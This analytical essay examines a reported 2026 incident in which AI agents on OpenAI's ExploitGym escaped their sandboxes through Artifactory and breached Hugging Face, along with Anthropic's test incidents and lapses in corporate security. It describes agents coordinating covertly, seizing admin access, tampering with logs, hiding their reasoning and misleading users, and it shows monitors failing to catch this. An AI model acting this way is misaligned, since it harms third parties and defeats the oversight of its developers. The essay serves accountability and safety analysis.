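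The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a security flaw, and the agent has to exploit the flaw and bring back a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install extra software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Artifactory ran on OpenAI's own servers and could fetch packages from the internet, and the agents got out of the sandboxes through it.

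### From the first sighting to the disclosure

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Its spreadsheet task depended on files it could not access. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up.

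By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorized internet access, but the work continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, lists weak escalation of such early signs among the causes of the breach.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which will open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory the day before, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders knew this. Even so, the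 responders had a largely correct diagnosis two weeks before the breach.

Heavy agent traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, along with added software that let agents run commands, which meant someone had taken administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known holes, rebuilt the system and told JFrog about the flaw. The rebuild accidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what it meant. Yet one team had seen it in May, and responders had described it on 27 June.

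OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory, and they soon had a new message board. OpenAI had fixed particular holes but not the underlying setup, in which sandboxed agents could reach a shared server with internet access. It was also still not monitoring the agents' reasoning.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories.

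Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

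Three alerts reached OpenAI's staff between 27 June and 19 July. All three came from problems in OpenAI's own systems, and none from the attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that OpenAI guarded against its own losses more carefully than other people's, because almost any company's security tools monitor its own network first. All three alerts came at weekends, when companies tend to leave the first judgement to whoever is on call.

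### Filters switched off, and monitors placed elsewhere

OpenAI runs its commercial models with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It switched these off for ExploitGym because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI uses the ExploitGym score to decide how much protection a model needs before release.

That reason does not apply to reasoning monitors, which can read the chain of thought without affecting the score. OpenAI attributes their absence to its priorities, not to the needs of the test. In its technical report, OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The summary describes slightly broader coverage, which included many training runs and most internal coding but not these evaluations. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it considered internal use and its largest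 training runs the riskiest work, because they can combine capable models with tools and sensitive systems.

This ranking was reasonable as long as the sandbox kept agents isolated, because a coding agent works on the company's real systems, while a sandboxed agent should be able to reach almost nothing. But in late May staff saw agents getting onto the internet, and after that isolation no longer justified leaving the evaluations unmonitored.

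OpenAI also left out the standing instructions and reviewing software that it provides with its products. When it later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's instructions and tool setup, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. An instruction to stay inside the sandbox should not make the exercise inside it much harder, and it may make the score more accurate, because an agent that steals an answer has not shown that it can find the flaw.

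The test gave agents a reason to stray from their assigned tasks. Its creators say that some tasks may be impossible, and the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, but doing so might have hidden a new model's ability to solve problems that earlier models could not.

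### What the agents wrote down

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

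The agents had little need to steal answers, because they had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most of those that came across it joined in anyway, though a few declined.

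At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so neither document resolves the difference. But the agents did not seem interested in disguising their chain of thought, and a monitor that read it would have found plain statements of what they were doing.

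OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is a somewhat generous comparison, because OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. OpenAI also replayed earlier cases of misbehaviour by another internal model with new monitoring in place. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor, but this was also a test on known cases.

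Paging the security team does not by itself stop an attack. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and agents were still creating administrator accounts at 16:48. In that time, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A warning a day before the breach would have left staff about 19 hours to spare if they had reacted as quickly as they did on 19 July, but it would have made no difference if they had reacted as they did on 27 June.

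### The employees' emails

In late September, The New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next republished, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. Two employees also told the Times that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that the company dismissed them or acted on them too slowly.

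Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The article quotes no denial of the exchange. The Times is not a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but its reporters saw the messages.

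The Decoder relays a Reuters report that supports the employees' account. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures said the company often ran several evaluations at once, which moved so fast and produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. When monitoring is off by default, someone has to request it, and people with a launch date to meet have little reason to do so.

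The emails are stronger evidence of a choice than anything in OpenAI's own report, because they contain a warning about the right problem and a reason for not acting on it. But the article does not name the executives who replied or establish that the emails were about ExploitGym. Also, only one of the two models involved had a launch date. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The schedule can explain the lack of monitoring on that model only indirectly, if OpenAI rushed to set up evaluations for its products and then used the same setup for research.

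### A new threat, a mistake or a choice

OpenAI says that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". This defence has some merit, because the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their own models escaped test environments, so OpenAI was not alone in misjudging the danger, although all four companies face the same commercial pressure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

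This defence is stronger for the design of the test environment than for the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. By then OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, use the message board, move through the network and take over a server. They could not have known which flaw the agents would find next, but they had good reason to expect another attempt. OpenAI was also already using reasoning monitors on its coding agents, so it did not have to develop the technique first.

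Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to disclose a similar incident from earlier in the year, in which its agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story in September. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew before July.

An employee told TIME, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July fit the pattern that Vaughan described at NASA. The security team treated the takeover as a set of software flaws to fix, but the agents' tendency to look for such flaws remained.

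The people on call have the strongest case for having made an honest mistake. OpenAI had given them alerting tools, they investigated promptly, and on 5 July they treated the compromise as serious. Other staff had information that might have changed the decision to restart. Still, the conclusion in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings is hard to dispute. OpenAI comes close to agreeing with it. Its technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

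Every known error in the sequence kept the tests running, which suggests pressure to continue more than chance. The evidence is not strong, because investigators look for the errors that led to a breach and would probably not report a test that somebody halted needlessly in June.

Perhaps OpenAI decided that monitoring would use too much compute. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers, while the two-week training pause after the breach amounts to 3.8% of a year's training. If its evaluations used less than about a fifth as much compute as training, monitoring them for a whole year would have used less compute than training lost in the pause. Before the breach, however, OpenAI would have had to weigh monitoring against only the chance of a pause. If that chance was one in ten, the evaluations would have had to use less than about 2% as much compute as training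 for monitoring to save more compute than it used, on average. Counting Hugging Face's losses and the delay to OpenAI's largest training run would strengthen the case for monitoring. OpenAI has described a balance between security and usefulness, but it gives no figures that would show whether it made such a calculation beforehand.

A new threat explains some of the holes in the sandbox, and poor communication explains much of what went wrong between May and July. Neither explains why the evaluations still had no reasoning monitors after employees had complained about the lack of them. The best available explanation is that the tests had to keep to the release schedule, as the executives reportedly said. The full emails, with dates, would confirm or weaken this explanation, as would the on-call notes from 27 June and the record of who approved the restart on 7 July and why.

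### New monitoring, and an early failure

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it requires them for all use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions together.

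OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The rule also makes the decision easier for the person on call, who might otherwise fear being blamed for halting an expensive run over a false alarm.

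The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem. OpenAI reports that on 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a test, in which a model was using outside accounts and services without permission. The institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. It already had a warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week earlier.

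On 20 September, OpenAI's new system was slow to stop an agent in training that had found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet. The agent used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes an OpenAI report saying that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows for severe alerts. The questions did no known harm, but an agent could have caused harm in that time.

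OpenAI had argued in advance that the training was safe because the model could not reach the live internet and monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the model could reach the internet. A later review found other unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed, which weakened the claim about monitoring.

On 25 September, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It also added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of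 which would have prevented the agent's access.

Reasoning monitors have a limit that more spending may not remove, because they depend on the model writing down what it is doing. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI disclosed when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September that the model was "less monitorable" than before and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. The agents in July had been unusually open in their written reasoning. If later models are less open, isolation and network logs will matter more, and OpenAI is strengthening those as well.

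The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the breach, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Reassigning the work does not necessarily reduce it, so the number of people assigned to it before and after would be more informative than whether the team kept its name.

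### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be risky, and sometimes misled users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A different model had reached the public chatbot eight days earlier.

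The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at sticking with difficult work. In an interview summarised in Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and respect for limits. OpenAI had trained the research model behind the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent, so it had recent experience of what could go wrong.

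OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release the model. Anthropic launched a competitor, Sonnet 5.5, on the day news came out that OpenAI was withholding its model, and OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day. The decision to withhold it anyway is good evidence that failed safety tests could by then stop a release. But ignoring those tests had also become riskier for OpenAI. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

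Customers also notice faults like these. They may well complain or cancel if an agent lies about finished work or uses an outside service without asking, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Customers would not have complained in June that ExploitGym was running without a monitor, so OpenAI did not have the same reason to add one.

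## Years of warnings about OpenAI's internal security

A developer also has to protect its models and research from people. If a spy or disloyal employee steals OpenAI's secrets, OpenAI is the first to suffer, though the public may suffer too if a hostile government gets the technology. So if OpenAI left its secrets exposed for years, as some of its staff say, race pressure and rewards for measurable work are likelier causes than externalities.

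### The 2023 intrusion and the memo

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, in an article reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Its two unnamed sources said the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, that it had fixed the underlying problem.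 Because OpenAI kept quiet, other developers with similar forums had no warning for more than a year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said he had already written a memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against foreign spies. In an interview summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said most of the leaders who saw the memo found it helpful. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Leaders then made clear they were very unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. According to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, the department told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

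OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. The immediate reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, which OpenAI said contained sensitive information about its planning for very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that the timeline was already public. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the security memo. A spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that these "did not lead to his separation".

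The two accounts contradict each other, and the written warning and the notes from the dismissal meeting would probably show which is right. Even in Aschenbrenner's version, the trouble started only when the memo went past the company's leaders to the board. If that is right, other employees had a reason to keep their warnings from the board, the one body that could overrule the executives.

### What staff told Reuters

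In November 2026, Reuters reported that some employees had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The story, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, relies mainly on five unnamed people. They said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with rivals such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

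Their main complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and anyone who could open it could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools and did not always test the changes for security problems.

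OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews its internal tools. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said OpenAI was one of the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in security.

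This reply addresses the most serious fear, theft of the models themselves, but is less reassuring about research methods, which a well-funded rival could use to build its own model. OpenAI also did not say when it introduced the restrictions, so they may be recent. It told Reuters that the hacker in the 2023 intrusion had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but Reuters reports that the hacker took details about GPT-4. If both statements are true, OpenAI had left those details where every employee could read them, which is what the staff were complaining about.

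Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, is one of the few critics to speak under his own name. He wrote on X that because competition is so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. He clearly describes race pressure, but he is writing about AI leaders in general and does not point to any particular decision.

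Most of the rest comes from unnamed people. The claims about code access are the firmest, because OpenAI disputed how much the shared repository contained but not that it existed. The claim about leaders' priorities is weaker because it rests on impressions some employees took from conversations, whereas New York Times reporters themselves saw the emails about test monitoring. People who left a company unhappy may also be more willing to talk to reporters. Nobody has published OpenAI's security budget, so outsiders cannot compare its spending with the value of what it protects.

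### The daily cost of access limits

Access limits slow research. Suppose an engineer's training run keeps failing because of a problem another team solved last month. If all the code is open, the engineer can search for the error and find the solution in minutes. If it is restricted, the engineer has to learn that the solution exists, request access, and wait for approval. Often the engineer will never hear of it and will solve the problem again from scratch. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a relatively open research culture because it attracts staff and encourages breakthroughs.

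A manager who tightens access will hear complaints within the week but, as at the companies Repenning and Sterman studied, will get little credit for preventing problems. The company may not even notice a successful theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Some invented figures show how lopsided this is. Suppose that access limits cost each engineer 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, or about 3% of their time, and that research slows by the same proportion. The company then loses about 11 days of progress a year. Suppose also that a theft would let its main rival catch up by six months. The limits pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by

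11.4 days / 182.5 days ≈ 6 percentage points.

At that break-even point, the limits prevent one theft every 16 years on average but burden every engineer every working day. Few managers stay in a job long enough to see the benefit. If a theft would harm the public as much as it harms the company, society breaks even at about 3 percentage points. Between the two break-even points, the company reasonably refuses limits that would benefit society overall.

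The calculation treats all code alike. Restricting access only to the most sensitive projects would take much less of engineers' time and still protect what a thief wants most. OpenAI says it does roughly this. Recording who opens which files takes engineers almost no time, so the need for speed would not be a good reason to skip it.

OpenAI cannot solve the problem through hiring alone. The Times noted in 2024 that federal and California law prevent the company from refusing to hire people because of their nationality, and that policy researchers warned that barring foreign talent could significantly slow American AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best minds and had to work out the risks that came with them. OpenAI therefore has to rely on controlling what employees can access.

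### What outside researchers found

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They had help from Anthropic's Claude models and got in through OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software. They write in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) that they reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They submitted a harmless change to the shared repository to prove they had access without reading anything sensitive.

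This supports part of what Reuters' sources said, since an outsider with an ordinary employee's account could get into the repository. It does not show how much an intruder could have read there, because the researchers chose not to look.

OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the report, on a Saturday, and rootxharsh and colleagues praised its speed. According to the New York Times article in DT Next, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, initially wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised. In September, OpenAI paid them $6,500 and pointed out that its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded the forum they had used to get in. A company has good reason to set such limits, especially when the software belongs to someone else, but a real attacker would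 ignore them.

That September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that endangered customers rather than OpenAI's secrets. An attacker who had already compromised a ChatGPT user's device could see the user's entire chat history and invisibly interact with their browser sessions. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report languished in the bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for such a severe flaw. The Times article is the only account of this case, and it includes only a general reply from OpenAI, which said it took immediate action on flaws reported by independent researchers.

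OpenAI has since raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is about 26 times what Hacktron received. Bigger rewards should attract more reports, but they would not have solved Wardle's main problem of getting the right engineers to look at his.

### The recording device

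On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder in a conference room where executives meet and brief government officials. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, on a charge of illegally intercepting conversations. *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he had no authority to use the room and had asked an internal tool where the company's leaders met. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that investigators also found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identification.

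Prosecutors say that Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. But the complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, and prosecutors have not said what he wanted to do with any recordings. His lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character. The defence also disputes that he was about to flee, saying he bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, according to AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to Saudi*. A judge ordered him held without bail on 19 October.

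Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them, but it is only weak evidence of underinvestment. The room had no camera, and the recorder stayed there for several days, but the hardware sells for $24 and a determined employee could hide one in almost any office. OpenAI's staff found the recorder, used the company's models to trace it to a suspect, and called in the FBI, which executives had not done in 2023. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card and says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

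One detail of the case fits the older warnings better. According to a court filing that Reuters cites, Alfozan used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, an engineer with no obvious need to know executives' travel plans could look them up, and an AI tool made the search easy.

### A quarter of the production engineers

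In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. That figure comes from one of Reuters' unnamed sources. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a page about its automated defences, describes what may be the same effort, a recent "security sprint" in which more than 250 people worked with the urgency of an incident response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that the company also began using AI to sort almost all security alerts before they reach human analysts.

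If the source is right about the quarter, a shortage of engineers does not explain the earlier gaps, because the people who moved to security in August were already working at OpenAI on other things. The company had become willing to give up more product work.

OpenAI may have moved engineers to security work in August because the threat had grown. In July, it learned that its own agents could string together unknown flaws, and that three outsiders with a rival's model could reach its code within days. Security work was worth more in August than a year earlier, so even a company that had made the right choice before might still have moved engineers then. The greater threat explains the size of the response better than it explains the delay, because employees were complaining about security before ChatGPT existed, and limiting who can read which files is a standard defence against human thieves.

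OpenAI had taken steps on security in the meantime. Knight said in 2024 that the company had started investing in it years before ChatGPT, and that year OpenAI hired Stuckey and added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. But the 2023 intrusion, which the public did not know about, prompted no response on the scale of the one in August 2026. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company and drew the White House's attention. The contrast suggests that public exposure did more to make OpenAI act than the loss of its own secrets, although the Hugging Face breach was also the larger event and came when models were far more capable.

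OpenAI announced another security sprint on 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment on its story. A sprint is good for clearing a backlog of known flaws, but access rules and tool reviews need steady work because every new project or modified sandbox can open a gap. OpenAI also cautions that counting a fix as complete does not mean the repair has been independently verified. Sottiaux, who will lead the work, runs product development, so he can assign engineers whom a separate security team would have to request. But he will also have to decide whether those engineers stay on security when a product is late.

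## Anthropic's test incidents and its security lapses

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps test whether OpenAI's gaps came from caring too little about safety, because Anthropic has long presented itself as more careful than its rivals. In 2023 it became the first developer to publish a safety framework. In 2026 it found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and that nobody had noticed for months.

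### Four incidents in the test records

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff saw suspicious runs the same day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The company described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

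Each model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 put malware online that ran on 15 real computers, and then got into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

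Anthropic's first search missed some runs with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. These runs included a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had happened in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as serious.

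### An open connection and a thin sample

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, and says neither company knew the machines had live internet access. It admits that checking every network path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Staff would have had time to act on an alert, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

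Irregular told Axios that it was still conducting its own investigation and that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was also the testing company in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Some of the fault may therefore lie in how Irregular set up its environments or explained them to clients.

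Anthropic had software that reviewed its models' activity, but it checked only a tiny sample of work of this kind. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, one monitor checked 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents took inside the company, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. The post says that all the cyber incidents happened in the second category.

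If the monitor picked single actions at random, it would have checked about two in every 1,000. When Anthropic later ran it on the full records of the incidents, it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack and about 1% of Mythos 5's. At those rates, a 0.2% sample would produce about one flag per 1,000 actions for Opus 4.7 and one per 50,000 for Mythos 5. Checking every action would have produced about 500 flags per 1,000 actions for Opus 4.7, but it would have taken 500 times as much computing for that category.

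For Mythos 5, a bigger sample would have helped much less. The model kept writing in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which read that reasoning, treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of them. This gap in Anthropic's monitoring therefore had little to do with money, because the monitor worked better with less text to read. OpenAI's reasoning monitors may have the same weakness.

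In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developer intends. It retreated from that view in a later assessment, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. When researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

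The UK AI Security Institute noticed its own incident within days, whereas Anthropic took months to notice its own. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran its tests from 25 to 28 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and 10 of the 122 runs led to unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of the risk, and had not addressed whether anyone saw unusual network traffic before 23 July or who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, which is the main reason to doubt that OpenAI's failure was innocent. Nobody has published comparable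 evidence about Anthropic.

### What Anthropic changed by the end of August

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. It has since built software that checks for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incident transcripts, though the company already knew about these cases.

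Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to follow new rules. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They must state in the prompt what the model may not do, rather than just saying that it has no internet connection. They must confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for a way round it. They must also monitor the model continuously and end any run in which it acts outside the permitted limits.

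Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests, while it put these protections in place. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It had resumed most of them by 31 August. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that the pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. The company was therefore able to add these protections once it had decided to delay some testing and training.

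### The security work that began in April

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says this effort began in early April, before it knew of any of the incidents, although ITPro presented it as part of the response to the July discoveries. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older controls could not handle, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

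The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Engineers could return to their old jobs only after their team had met strict criteria, and most teams had met them by early summer. Engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

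This is good evidence that Anthropic's stated priority affects what it does. OpenAI made a comparable move in August, after a public scandal. But Anthropic also had an embarrassing lapse before it announced Mythos, when Fortune learned of the model from a database the company had left open to the public. That may have helped the security team's case.

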